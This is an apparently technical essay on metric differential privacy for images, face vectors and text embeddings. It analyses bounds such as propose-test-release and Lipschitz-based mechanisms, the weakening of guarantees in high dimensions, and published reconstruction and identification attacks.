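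It is also unclear whether deleted pixels receive noise. The formula adds noise to every pixel, but the calculation of total distortion counts only the noise on the remaining pixels. If the deleted pixels receive none, their exact zeros reveal the mask.

With ten participants, sharing pictures raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 72.9% to 80.1% at ε = 5 and to 83.5% at ε = 20. Masked pictures resisted membership inference and reconstruction better than unmasked ones with the same noise. The designer could also make the formal claim valid by using one public mask for all pictures, at least within a fixed radius.

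### A bound near one photograph

Global bounds are loose partly because they cover inputs that no camera would produce. A local Lipschitz constant measures only how much the network can stretch distances within a neighbourhood of one input, and is often much smaller.

The local constant depends on the private picture, so noise scaled to it can reveal which picture was used. Suppose the phone releases a single feature and sets the scale of its Laplace noise to the local constant, which is 1 for one portrait and 10 for a similar one. If the released value is 50 away from the true values for both portraits, it is about 3 × 10¹⁸ times as likely under the second portrait.

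Propose-test-release, which Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei introduced in 2009, avoids this leak. *Rényi Differential Privacy of Propose-Test-Release* (Wang, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2022) describes the method for ordinary databases. For example, a hospital might want to publish its patients' median age. One person could move the median by decades in a contrived database where half the patients are aged 0 and half are aged 100, but in a real database the patients around the median are usually only days apart in age.

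The hospital proposes a sensitivity bound without looking at the data. It then counts how many records would have to change before the bound became false, adds Laplace noise to that count, and compares the result with a threshold. If the noisy count passes the threshold, the hospital publishes the median with noise scaled to the proposed bound. Otherwise it refuses to answer, or answers with much more noise.

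The margin is safe to use because changing one record moves it by at most 1, even when the median changes a lot. If the bound is false, the margin is zero, and the test passes only when the noise alone exceeds the threshold. The hospital sets the threshold high enough to make this rare, and δ accounts for the small chance that it still happens.

### Testing a neural network before release

For a neural network, the safety margin is far too expensive to compute. It would require the local sensitivity around every possible input, when even one such calculation is hard. Singh and colleagues replace it with a quantity that the phone can compute from one neighbourhood. Their procedure has five steps:

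1. An embedder turns the picture into 8 numbers, or 10 for faces. It is the encoder half of a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with extra pressure to keep its code simple. The distance between two pictures is the largest difference in any of these numbers.
2. A second network, the obfuscator, processes the embedding. Its designer proposes a bound Δ on its local Lipschitz constant, equal to the average over the training pictures plus three standard deviations.
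3. The phone searches for the largest radius, starting from R, at which the obfuscator's local Lipschitz constant is still at most Δ. Half of this radius is the test statistic. If the bound fails even at R, the statistic is zero.
4. The phone adds Laplace noise of scale R/ε to the statistic and refuses to send anything unless the result exceeds ln(1/δ)·R/ε.
5. If the test passes, the phone sends the obfuscator's output with Laplace noise based on Δ.

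The result is a radius-limited guarantee for all embeddings within R of each other. The theorem gives it parameters 2ε and δ/2, because the test and the release each use ε. Distance is measured by d_g, the distance induced by the embedder, so the proof covers only the obfuscator. It does not limit how far a small change in the pixels can move the embedding.

The test is hard to pass. Singh and colleagues used R = 0.5 and δ = 0.05 for the handwritten digits in MNIST. At ε = 1 the threshold is 1.5, so the bound must hold out to a radius of 3 for a 50% chance of release, and to 5.3 for a 95% chance. Training pulls the features of a β-VAE towards a standard normal distribution, in which nearly all values lie between −3 and 3. A neighbourhood of radius 3 around a typical digit would therefore cover most of the space that digits occupy, so the "local" bound at ε = 1 is probably close to a global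 one.

A δ of 0.05 is also far larger than usual. If the proposed bound is false for some picture, the phone still releases it one time in 40, possibly with too little noise.

The phone needs the exact local constant at each step of the search. Singh and colleagues compute it with LipMip, an existing program that turns the calculation into a mixed-integer optimisation problem. The whole procedure took 2 seconds per digit and 3.5 seconds per face on an ordinary processor. The running time rose steeply with the number of input dimensions, which is a practical reason to measure distance on 8 or 10 numbers instead of thousands of pixels.

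### More accurate than local privacy permits

The best obfuscator overall combined three kinds of training. Adversarial training pits it against a network that tries to rebuild the picture, contrastive training shapes the distances between its outputs, and added noise makes the classifier more tolerant. Accuracy on digits, clothing and a two-way label for faces was:

| Pictures | Blind guess | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | No formal noise |
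|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 51.4% | 75.1% | 89.1% | 91.2% | 92.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 37.1% | 55.4% | 67.8% | 69.5% | 70.6% |
| UTKFace | 50% | 65.0% | 69.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 71.2% |

Adversarial training by itself did not help. On MNIST at ε = 1 it reached 32.9%, while a plain encoder reached 42.8%. Giving it more weight lowered the obfuscator's local Lipschitz constant, and therefore the noise, but also removed information that the classifier needed.

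The 51.4% accuracy is higher than any mechanism with local differential privacy could achieve at the same parameters. After the theorem's doubling, ε is 2 and δ is 0.025, which limits accuracy on ten classes to about 46%. The digits are not equally frequent, but the differences are small and do not change this limit.

Singh and colleagues exceed it by giving up the guarantee for distant pairs. Local privacy would make a 3 and an 8 hard to tell apart, while their guarantee covers only embeddings within 0.5 of each other. Chaining extends it very little, because δ is already large and grows with every step. By the third step δ is greater than 1, so the guarantee implies nothing about embeddings more than 1 apart. Most pairs of digits are probably further apart than that.

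Singh, Vepakomma and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material*, also compare the method with two local mechanisms, which reached 10% and 10.8% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 1. These are weak baselines, since local differential privacy allows up to 23% accuracy at that ε, even with δ = 0.

They then trained networks to reconstruct the pictures from the noisy outputs. For digits, the structural similarity between reconstruction and original fell from 0.71 with the least noise (ε = 10, R = 0.1) to 0.18 with the most (ε = 1, R = 1). For faces, it fell only from 0.52 to 0.42. At the radius of 0.1 used in the face experiments, reducing ε from 10 to 1 lowered the score from 0.52 to 0.48. Most of whatever protection the faces have must therefore come from reducing them to ten numbers before adding noise.

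### Does the proof hold?

One lemma in the proof is false as stated. According to the lemma, the test statistics of two embeddings never differ by more than the distance between the embeddings. But the statistic is at least R/2 when the bound holds at R, and zero when it does not. With R = 0.5, the bound can hold for one embedding and fail for another 0.01 away, so their statistics differ by at least 0.25.

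The theorem still holds because it requires only a weaker form of the lemma, that the statistic changes by at most R between points within distance R of each other. Suppose the bound holds at radius R around x but fails at radius R around x′. The neighbourhood of x with radius R + d(x,x′) contains the one around x′, so the bound fails there too. The search around x must stop by that radius, which is at most 2R, and halving it gives at most R. If the bound holds at R for both points, the statistics differ by at most half the distance between them. Noise of scale R/ε is therefore enough to give a factor of e^ε. A graded guarantee would not hold, because the jump can change the test's output probabilities by a factor of e^(ε/2) for two almost identical embeddings.

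The printed noise scale for the released output, Δ/ε, also needs correcting. Two embeddings at distance R can have outputs ΔR apart, so the scale should be ΔR/ε. The printed scale gives more noise than needed when R is below 1 and too little when R is above 1. The experiments probably used the correct scale, because the scores in the reconstruction tests depend strongly on R at a fixed ε and stay roughly constant when R and ε grow together.

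The algorithm in the supplement by Singh and colleagues has larger problems, because it omits R from the noise in the test as well and its search never returns zero. A picture that fails the bound at R = 0.5 gets a statistic of 0.25, and at ε = 10 it would pass the printed test about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. The main paper is therefore the better guide for implementing the method. The two documents also list one set of results under different values of ε. The 91.2% on MNIST, for example, appears under ε = 10 in the paper and ε = 7 in the supplement.

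With these repairs, the guarantee for embeddings within R is sound. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the phone may refuse to process unusual pictures, that LipMip handles only networks with ReLU layers, and that a suitable R may be hard to choose. They do not report how often the test refused, which matters because someone with an unusual face might never get an answer from the age estimator.

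### The same inequality as a defence against altered pictures

Much of the work on Lipschitz constants comes from research on adversarial examples, pictures with small changes that make a classifier fail. Lecuyer and colleagues noticed that differential privacy with a distance on images already limits such changes. Their system, PixelDP, adds noise inside a classifier so that its scores satisfy a radius-limited guarantee. If a score lies between 0 and 1, its average over the noise then obeys

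E[score(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[score(x′)] + δ

for every altered picture x′ within the radius. The label cannot change if the average score of the winning class is more than e^(2ε) times the runner-up's, plus (1 + e^ε)·δ. One factor of e^ε allows for the winner's score falling, and the other for the runner-up's score rising. With average scores of 0.9 and 0.05 and no δ, the prediction is safe for any ε below 1.44. If Laplace noise gives ε = 1 at distance 0.1, no change smaller than 0.14 can alter the label.

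For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Lecuyer and colleagues added the noise in a small autoencoder placed in front of an existing classifier. For 60% of test pictures, the combination gave the correct class and a proof that no change to the picture of Euclidean length up to 0.1 could alter that answer. Its ordinary accuracy was 8.5 percentage points lower than the original classifier's.

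These figures do not apply to privacy. PixelDP has the original picture and can run it through the network repeatedly with fresh noise, and a few hundred runs are typically enough to estimate the average scores. If a phone sent a server 300 such outputs, simple addition would make the total ε 300 times as large as for one output. The phone can therefore send only one or a few noisy outputs, and the server has to work with those.

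### Bounding the average error of a reconstruction

A Lipschitz constant describes the direction in which a network stretches distances most. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, use an average over all directions instead. Let J be the Jacobian of the encoder, the matrix that shows how fast each output changes with each pixel. For a picture with n pixels and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, their measure is

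F = Tr(JᵀJ) / (nσ²).

The trace adds up the squared slopes, so F is large when the output responds strongly to the pixels and the noise is small. Any reconstruction that is right on average has a mean squared error of at least 1/F per pixel.

Real attackers also use what they know about pictures in general, and their guesses are usually biased. For them, Maeng and colleagues prove that the error, averaged over all pictures, is at least 1/(F̄ + P), where F̄ is the average of F and P measures the attacker's prior knowledge. In one of their tests, pixels follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, so P = 400. An attacker who always guesses the mean has an error of 0.0025. If F̄ is also 400, the bound is 0.00125, half of that attacker's error.

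Scaling the noise to an encoder's average stretch instead of its maximum allows much less noise. For example, an encoder for 784-pixel images might stretch one direction by a factor of 10 and shrink all the others to a tenth. Its Lipschitz constant is 10, but its root-mean-square stretch is only 0.37. Noise scaled to 0.37 leaves the stretched direction poorly protected, which a metric guarantee would not allow because it must hold in every direction.

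Accuracy is correspondingly high. Maeng and colleagues split a ResNet-18 between a phone and a server and set 1/F to 10. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.4% when the phone ran only the first layer and 91.4% when it ran the first four blocks, compared with 92.7% without noise. They also compared their method with an encoder that satisfies a form of standard differential privacy. When both had to guarantee that unbiased attacks would have an error of at least 0.01, accuracy was 87.5% with their method and 33% with the differentially private encoder.

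A low average can still allow a serious leak. With 3,072 colour values and 1/F = 10, the trace is about 307. If all of it lay in one direction, an observer could estimate the picture's position along that direction with a standard deviation of about 0.06. That could be enough to reveal a trait, even if the average error over all pixels stayed large. Maeng and colleagues leave the inference of such properties to future work and note that the error for individual pictures may fall below the average bound.

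The formula for F also assumes that σ does not depend on the picture. If the phone adjusts σ to each picture's own Jacobian to reach a target F, the size of the noise leaks information that F does not count, as it does with a local Lipschitz constant. Prior knowledge is another source of error, since P has to be estimated for real images. With very little smoothing noise on the CIFAR-10 pictures, the estimate was too low and an attack beat the supposed bound.

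Maeng and colleagues criticise an earlier, anonymous version of Singh and colleagues' framework because closeness in an embedding, and therefore R, is hard to interpret. Squared error in pixels is easier to interpret, but it has the weaknesses of any pixel distance.

### What a useful encoding must reveal

Carlini and colleagues broke InstaHide and also proved limits that apply to every encoder. If classifiers can learn many unrelated yes-or-no traits from the same encodings, each with better than chance accuracy, then an attacker can tell which of two random pictures produced a given encoding, even if both have the same task label.

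The attacker combines the classifiers. Suppose there are 100 traits, and each classifier correctly predicts its trait from an encoding 75% of the time. The attacker works out the traits of both candidate pictures and compares them with the predictions. The true picture matches about 75 predictions and the other about 50. If the errors are independent, each count typically varies by only 4 or 5, so the attacker is nearly always right.

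An encoder that serves a single task can avoid this result by sending only the label, so that all pictures with the same label have the same encoding. But Carlini and colleagues prove that if an encoding is useful and makes pictures of the same class indistinguishable, anyone with access to the encoder can efficiently extract an almost perfect classifier from it. We therefore don't currently know how to build such an encoder for tasks that no known classifier performs almost perfectly.

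Singh and colleagues cite these results as a formal version of their claim that local differential privacy is too restrictive for a prediction service. The theorems do not exclude a metric guarantee, because they concern pictures drawn at random, which are usually far apart under any sensible distance. Carlini and colleagues say the theorems do not rule out protection against reconstruction, and that ruling it out would first require choosing a metric suited to the context.

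## Why does the guarantee weaken on high-dimensional learned representations?

Face encoders often represent a picture with 512 numbers, and some use thousands. In n dimensions, Euclidean Laplace noise has an average length of n/ε. For a 512-entry vector of length 1, noise at ε = 5 is therefore about 100 times as long as the vector. Designers raise ε to get usable results, which is why the image systems of 2021 used values in the hundreds or thousands. At those values, the bound places almost no limit on how well an attacker can tell two different faces apart, so the case for privacy depends on evidence that attacks failed in tests.

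### Distances bunch together

A metric guarantee is most useful when some inputs are near and others far. In high dimensions, unrelated vectors tend to be about equally far apart. If two vectors of length 1 point in random directions, the cosine of the angle between them averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. Their distance is therefore close to √2, or 1.41, and varies less as n grows:

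| Dimensions | Pairs within 1.3 | Pairs within 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35% | 63% |
| 64 | 11% | 84% |
| 512 | 0.02% | 99.8% |

In eight dimensions, a designer can choose a radius that covers a third or two thirds of all pairs. In 512 dimensions, a radius of 1.3 covers almost no unrelated faces, while a radius of 1.5 covers nearly all of them. A guarantee limited to a radius of 1.5 is therefore close to local differential privacy and limits accuracy in a similar way.

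Real features are not random, so two pictures of one person usually lie closer together than pictures of two different people. A guarantee that uses this difference in distance hides which picture of a person the phone sent, but leaves the person distinguishable from strangers.

Bunching also affects which outputs the noise produces. *d_X-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality* studies a common text mechanism that adds Laplace noise to a word's vector and outputs the word closest to the result. Across several embedding models and values of ε, the output was almost always either the original word or a completely dissimilar one. Close synonyms hardly ever appeared, although the metric is supposed to make them more likely than dissimilar words.

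Another word can replace the original only if the noise moves the original's vector more than halfway towards the other word's. In n dimensions, the noise along any fixed direction has a standard deviation of about √n/ε. With 512 dimensions, ε = 120, one synonym at distance 1.2 and 10,000 unrelated words at distance 1.41, the noise brings the vector closer to the synonym than to the original less than 0.1% of the time. Each unrelated word has a chance of only about 0.01%, but there are 10,000 of them, so on average about one ends up closer than the original. A small increase in noise therefore takes the word from staying unchanged to being replaced by an unrelated one.

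Words with no close neighbours tend to survive text sanitization, and names are often such words. *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models* (Pang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example at ε = 8, in which a man introduces himself as Tony, from Nova Scotia, living in Taichung with his Taiwanese wife. The mechanism changed "well" to "making" and "woman" to "babies", but left "Tony", "Taichung" and "Nova Scotia" untouched. An unusual face in a sparse part of feature space also lacks close neighbours, so it tends to survive too.

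### A gallery of 1,000 faces

Suppose an observer knows that a noisy vector came from one of 1,000 people, all equally likely, whose feature vectors are all about D apart. The ceiling from local differential privacy then applies with εD in place of ε, so the observer's certainty about any candidate is at most

1 / (1 + 999·e^(−εD)).

This gives a limit of about 13% at εD = 5 and 96% at εD = 10, so doubling the exponent turns a fairly reassuring guarantee into a nearly worthless one. The limit passes 50% at εD ≈ 6.9, the natural logarithm of 999.

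To stay at the 13% limit in 512 dimensions, the phone needs noise about 100 times as long as the distance between two faces. In eight dimensions, noise 1.6 times as long as the largest distance would be enough.

These figures are limits, and in high dimensions a real attacker falls far short of them. With equally likely candidates, the best possible attack is simply to pick the face whose vector is closest to the noisy one. Approximating the noise along each direction by a normal distribution gives its success rate:

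| εD | Limit from the guarantee | Best attack in 512 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 96% | 0.3% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 6% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 46% |
| 150 | almost 100% | 91% |

As with the 28×28 images, the limit covers even very rare outputs, while the evidence in a typical output depends on εD/√n instead of εD. A designer can therefore defend a value such as εD = 50 for a single picture, but must rely on this calculation and on the assumption that the faces are evenly spread, because the guarantee itself would allow the observer to be certain.

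### Splitting the budget among the coordinates

The same problem appears when a designer adds noise to each coordinate separately. Under the Euclidean rule for separate coordinates, which Qiu proves, the squares of their ε values may add up to at most ε². The reason is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: if the coordinates change by amounts t₁ to t_n, the exponents add up to

ε₁|t₁| + … + ε_n|t_n| ≤ √(ε₁² + … + ε_n²) · √(t₁² + … + t_n²).

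Splitting ε evenly across n coordinates gives each one ε/√n. With ε = 10 and 512 coordinates, each gets 0.44, so the Laplace noise has a scale of 2.3, while a typical coordinate of a unit-length vector is only 0.044. With eight coordinates, each gets 3.5, so the noise scale is 0.28 and a typical coordinate is 0.35.

An uneven split can help if the service needs only some of the coordinates. For example, if ten important coordinates get 3 each, their squares add up to 90 of the available 100, which leaves 0.14 for each of the other 502. Compared with the even split, the important coordinates then have about a seventh of the noise, and the rest have three times as much. Qiu's method chooses the split and the output probabilities together. Anything sensitive in the favoured coordinates loses protection, and the designer has to use public data to choose those coordinates.

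### Traits that lie along a long direction

Encoders separate inputs more by some traits than by others. Designers train a face recognition network to place different people far apart and pictures of the same person close together. The better it does this, the less a guarantee based on its distances hides identity. Other traits can be exposed in the same way without anyone intending it. If men's and women's faces form two separate clusters, the distance between the clusters lets an observer tell a man's face from a woman's.

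Spherical noise makes this worse, because most of its length goes into directions unrelated to the trait. Suppose two groups differ by 0.8 along one direction of a 512-dimensional space of unit vectors, and the phone uses ε = 50. The noise is ten times as long as the original vector, so a reconstructed portrait might be unrecognizable. But along the direction that separates the groups, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.45. An observer who checks which cluster the result is nearer to would identify the group correctly about 81% of the time.

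A failed reconstruction does not show that a trait is hidden. The recipient's task often requires some trait to remain recoverable, and if the server can estimate age from the noisy vector, so can anyone else who sees it.

### Several pictures of one person

In the gallery example, suppose the phone sends video instead of one photograph, with fresh noise on each frame and εD = 1 per frame. With one frame, the observer's certainty is at most 0.3%. The exponents add across frames, so the limit rises to 13% after five frames and 96% after ten. At 25 frames per second, ten frames take less than half a second.

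A real attacker needs longer. If the encoder gave the same vector for every frame, averaging the noisy vectors would identify the right person half the time after about 10,600 frames, or seven minutes of video, which is still only a short video call. Small head movements slow the attack only if they shift the vector in a consistent direction, since random movements average out along with the noise.

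The choice of metric can hide this growth. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* describes the problem for text, where many papers define the distance between two sentences as the sum of the distances between their words. Longer sentences are further apart under this metric even if they reveal no more about how their authors write, so ε stays small while the permitted exponent grows. The same happens if a designer adds up distances over the frames of a video. The published ε for a ten-second clip with 250 frames would be the same as for a single photograph.

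The phone can avoid the growth by combining the frames first and adding noise once. If two people's vectors are D apart in every frame, their averages over all the frames are at most D apart, so the exponent stays at εD. PrivacyRestore, a text method from Xie and colleagues, likewise puts all the sensitive passages into one vector before adding noise. However, the recipient gets only one summary and cannot follow changes from frame to frame.

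### Reconstructing pictures from noisy features

In *Can Differential Privacy Practically Protect Collaborative Deep Learning Inference for IoT?*, Ryu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of whether adding noise to features prevents reconstruction. They split an image classifier between a device and a server. The device ran the first layers, clipped each output to [−B, B], added Laplace noise of scale 2B/ε to it and sent the result to the server.

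Their attacker was the server, which knew the device's layers exactly. It started from an arbitrary picture and adjusted it until its features matched the noisy ones, with a penalty for pictures that were not smooth. With three layers on the device, the results were:

| Pictures | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at ε = 200 | When reconstructions became recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 93.0% | 92.1% | Some at ε = 500 |
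| Traffic signs | 92.9% | 88.5% | ε = 500 |
| STL-10 objects | 67.3% | 62.2% | Hardly any even at ε = 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 84.5% | 69.8% | After ε = 500, and by 2,000 |

Ryu and colleagues concluded that ε values between 100 and 200 tend to give a good balance, but their ε applies to each number in the output separately. Two pictures can differ by 2B in every number, so the exponent for the whole output can be as large as ε times how many numbers it contains. For an output of 32 × 32 × 96 numbers, the size of a layer in their network, ε = 200 allows an exponent of almost 20 million. The noise protected the pictures against this attack, but the formal guarantee added no protection.

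The attack was also limited because it treated the noisy features as exact and assumed only that pictures tend to be smooth. An attacker who trains a network on pairs of noisy features and original pictures, or who uses a modern image generator to fill in what the noise destroyed, could do better. Even features that yielded no recognisable picture let the server identify the digit correctly in 89% of the house-number pictures at ε = 5.

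### What attacks on text have shown

Researchers have attacked metric privacy for text more thoroughly than for images. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* tested whether a classifier could still identify the author of a film review after a mechanism had replaced its words. The data came from ten prolific reviewers on IMDb. One classifier trained on the original reviews. Another trained on reviews that had already been through the mechanism, which any attacker who knows the mechanism can produce. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the scores were:

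| ε | Author, trained on originals | Author, trained on noisy text | Positive or negative review, trained on noisy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

At ε = 10, the noise hides authors quite well from the weaker attack but hardly at all from the better one, so testing only the weaker attack would overstate the protection. The noise also damaged the useful information before the identifying information. At ε = 6, the classifier kept 59% of its score for authorship but only 31% for whether the review was positive. A person's style runs through hundreds of words, so an attacker can combine weak evidence from all of them, much as an observer of a video can from many frames.

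Pang and colleagues gave large language models a few examples of original and noisy passages, then asked them to restore new noisy passages. At ε = 12, the success rate on passages from Wikipedia was 72% for LLaMA-2, 82% for LLaMA-3, 91% for ChatGPT-4o and 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are much more capable.

Pang and colleagues attribute the results to the models having seen the original passages in training. A newly taken portrait is not in any training set, so the percentages do not carry over to it. They are more relevant to people whose pictures are already online. An attacker who has a candidate's profile photographs only needs to find the closest match, rather than reconstruct a face from noise.

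As with text, the failure of a weak attack on images doesn't show that they are private. *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* (2024) derives the best possible reconstruction attacks on noisy text and their success rates, which researchers can use to judge practical attacks. The best attack for reconstructing a whole image can't be computed because nobody can write down the probability of every possible photograph. But the best attack for identifying someone from a gallery of known people is easy, since the attacker only has to compute how likely the noisy vector is under each candidate and pick the candidate with the highest likelihood. A paper that reports only failed reconstructions has not run this simpler and stronger test.

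### When a stronger attack does worse

Recent work on sentence embeddings shows how much the choice of attack matters. An embedding inversion attack tries to recover a text from the single vector that an encoder produces for it, which is close to recovering a portrait from a face vector. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, compared three such attacks on vectors with Laplace noise. Vec2Text and GEIA use language models to write out the whole sentence, while MLC is a small network that predicts which words occurred. The share of sensitive words that each recovered was:

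| Attack | No noise | ε = 10 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | 60% | 22% | 7% |
| GEIA | 25% | 21% | 12% |
| MLC | 53% | 33% | 19% |

Vec2Text was the best attack on clean vectors but the worst at ε = 5. Tsai and colleagues used it as their default because it performed better, so most of their leakage figures probably understate what a simple classifier could find.

They also measured how often the attack recovered particular kinds of information in hospital notes. Without noise, it recovered the patient's sex in 88% of cases, a disease in 70% and the age in 58%. With Laplace noise at ε = 10, these rates fell to 43%, 23% and 32%. A coin toss would get the patient's sex right about half the time, so the 43% means that the attack often failed to write the right word, not that the vector concealed the patient's sex.

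### Low reconstruction at ε = 75

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports strong protection at a very large ε. Its system, PPFT, lets people send medical or legal questions to a language model without sending text. An encoder on the user's device produces a vector for each token (a word or part of one), averages the vectors in groups of four, and adds Euclidean Laplace noise at ε = 75. A language model on the server learns to answer from the noisy vectors.

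The attacker was GPT-2 medium, a language model from 2019, which was trained to reconstruct questions from clean vectors and then tested on noisy ones. Yoon and colleagues scored its output by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original wording appears in the right order. On medical questions, the score stayed below 0.25. The attack almost never recovered the patient's age or medical history, and it got the sex right 59% of the time. On legal questions, the score was 0.41, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to a long opening that many of the questions share.

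The formal guarantee cannot explain this success. For vectors of length 1, the largest distance is 2, so ε = 75 permits an exponent of 150 for a single vector. A medical question of 106 tokens produces 27 vectors, and changing one word can alter several of them because the encoder takes context into account. If all 27 change, the exponent can reach 4,050. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the exponents add up, but they match PPFT to other methods by its exponent per vector. The word-replacement method in their comparison had to keep its exponent to 150 for the whole text, which required far more noise.

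The text's protection came from the number of dimensions. The encoder's vectors have 1,024 entries, so the noise is on average 13.7 times as long as a vector of length 1. That is enough to confuse a small model that expects clean input, but not an observer who only has to choose between two possible questions. If the corresponding vectors for the two questions are 0.5 apart, the evidence from 27 vectors would typically give odds of about 100 million to one in favor of the correct question, and the observer would choose correctly about 99.9% of the time.

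PPFT's results support this. When the attacker trained on noisy vectors instead of clean ones, its score at ε = 75 reached 0.34 in at least one setting. The larger of the two server models also answered 59% and 70% of the questions correctly in two medical sets, so the noisy vectors reveal a good deal about what is wrong with the patient. Low reconstruction at ε = 75 is evidence only that GPT-2 medium could not reconstruct the questions. A different attack may still succeed, because the guarantee does not rule it out.

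### Using fewer dimensions

The most direct remedy is to release fewer numbers. In PPFT, averaging the vectors in groups of 16 instead of 4 lowered the reconstruction score on legal questions from 0.41 to 0.32, but it also lowered accuracy from 90% to 76%.

Sometimes the phone can drop dimensions without losing anything the task needs. *Matching Under Metric Privacy* considers pairing k private points with k public ones at the smallest total distance, for example to assign workers to tasks. Only the distances to the public points matter. Those points lie in a flat subspace of at most k − 1 dimensions, so each private point can be replaced by its nearest point in that subspace and one more number, its distance from the subspace. This keeps every relevant distance the same and never increases the distance between two private points. With 50 public reference portraits and 512-number face vectors,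 the phone would add noise to at most 50 numbers, and the noise vector would be about a tenth as long.

This works when the public references define the task. In other cases, someone has to decide which features to discard, and a service cannot recover them if it needs them later. Reducing the dimensions also brings the guarantee closer to what real attacks can achieve. An exponent of 10 is much closer to what an attacker can exploit in eight dimensions than in 512, so a designer has to use the smaller ε that fewer dimensions make practical.

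### Changing the shape of the noise

Directional noise, such as the von Mises–Fisher mechanism, changes only a vector's direction, which is useful when its length carries no meaning. The benefit is small in high dimensions because length is only one of hundreds of degrees of freedom. Tsai and colleagues compared Laplace noise with a directional mechanism at five values of ε on two datasets and found almost identical results. On one dataset at ε = 10, the attack recovered 22% of sensitive words under Laplace noise and 23% under directional noise, and the score on the useful task was the same under both.

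In *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2026) use directional noise for a narrower purpose and state clearly what it leaves exposed. Their system searches a company's private document collection. The user's device turns a query into a vector, randomises its direction and keeps only the sign of each of its 256 entries. The server uses these signs to select a few hundred or a few thousand documents, and encryption protects the exact comparison that follows.

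If every entry has the same size, two queries that differ in m signs are 2·√(m/256) = 0.125·√m apart. With ε defined per 0.125 of distance, the exponent is ε√m. The exponent is 2ε for a detail that changes four signs and 8ε for a change of topic that flips 64. Hua and colleagues accept that the server can distinguish topics, since different topics need different documents. Hiding the topic as well would require encrypted computation over the whole collection, and the amount of computation would grow with the collection's size.

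Treating the query as a direction preserves search quality far better than randomising each sign separately. At ε = 16 and δ = 0.000001, randomised response, which treats the signs separately, has to flip 46% of them, and the search results scored 0.03 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1. Directional noise and Gaussian noise both scored 0.54. But ε = 16 is a weak guarantee even for close neighbours, because it allows the probability of an output to differ by a factor of about 9 million between queries that differ in one sign.

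Another option is to put most of the noise where the sensitive information is. In SPARSE, a method by Tsai and colleagues, the user names a concept, such as diseases or cities. The method then takes sentences that mention the concept, deletes the relevant words, and learns which entries of the embedding best separate the original sentences from the edited ones. It adds more noise to those entries and less to the others, keeping the total variance unchanged.

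At ε = 10, this lowered the recovery of patients' sex from 43% to 28% and of diseases from 23% to 18%. In a separate test on sentence similarity, it lowered leakage from 22% to 19% while raising the useful score from 61 to 65. Words related to the concept also became harder to recover, though less so than the named words.

In exchange, SPARSE gives weaker protection to everything the user did not ask to hide. It satisfies the metric guarantee for a distance that weights each entry differently. Tsai and colleagues describe this as comparable to the Euclidean guarantee up to a constant, but the constant can be very large. An entry the method considers irrelevant can have a weight of only 0.000001, which makes the Euclidean ε for a change in that entry 1,000 times as large, or 10,000 when the stated ε is 10. A user who asks to hide only identity in a portrait might therefore leave the background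 nearly free of noise, including a street sign that shows where they live.

### Trusting a server

The remaining remedy is to let a trusted server see the original vectors and release only the final answer. *Matching Under Metric Privacy* shows how much this can reduce the error. If each person adds noise to their own n-dimensional point, the total distance of the matching exceeds the best possible by at most 2kn/ε on average. If the server instead adds noise to the distances between pairs, finds the best matching and publishes only who is matched with whom, the excess is at most 2k·ln(k)/ε, regardless of the number of dimensions.

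For 1,000 face vectors of 512 numbers at ε = 10, the first bound is about 102 per face and the second about 1.4. Two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the first bound is uninformative. The paper also proves that, up to a constant factor, no mechanism can guarantee an excess below k·min(n, log k)/ε for every input. The number of dimensions therefore matters up to roughly the logarithm of the number of points, which is about 7 for 1,000 faces. With more dimensions than that, a trusted server has the advantage.

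The server does not need noise that grows with the dimension because it publishes only an assignment, not a face vector. If it released the vectors, it would have to add the full noise. A trusted age estimator could similarly compute an age from the clear portrait and publish a noisy number, but this would not help the person in the original example, who added noise to keep the company from seeing their face.
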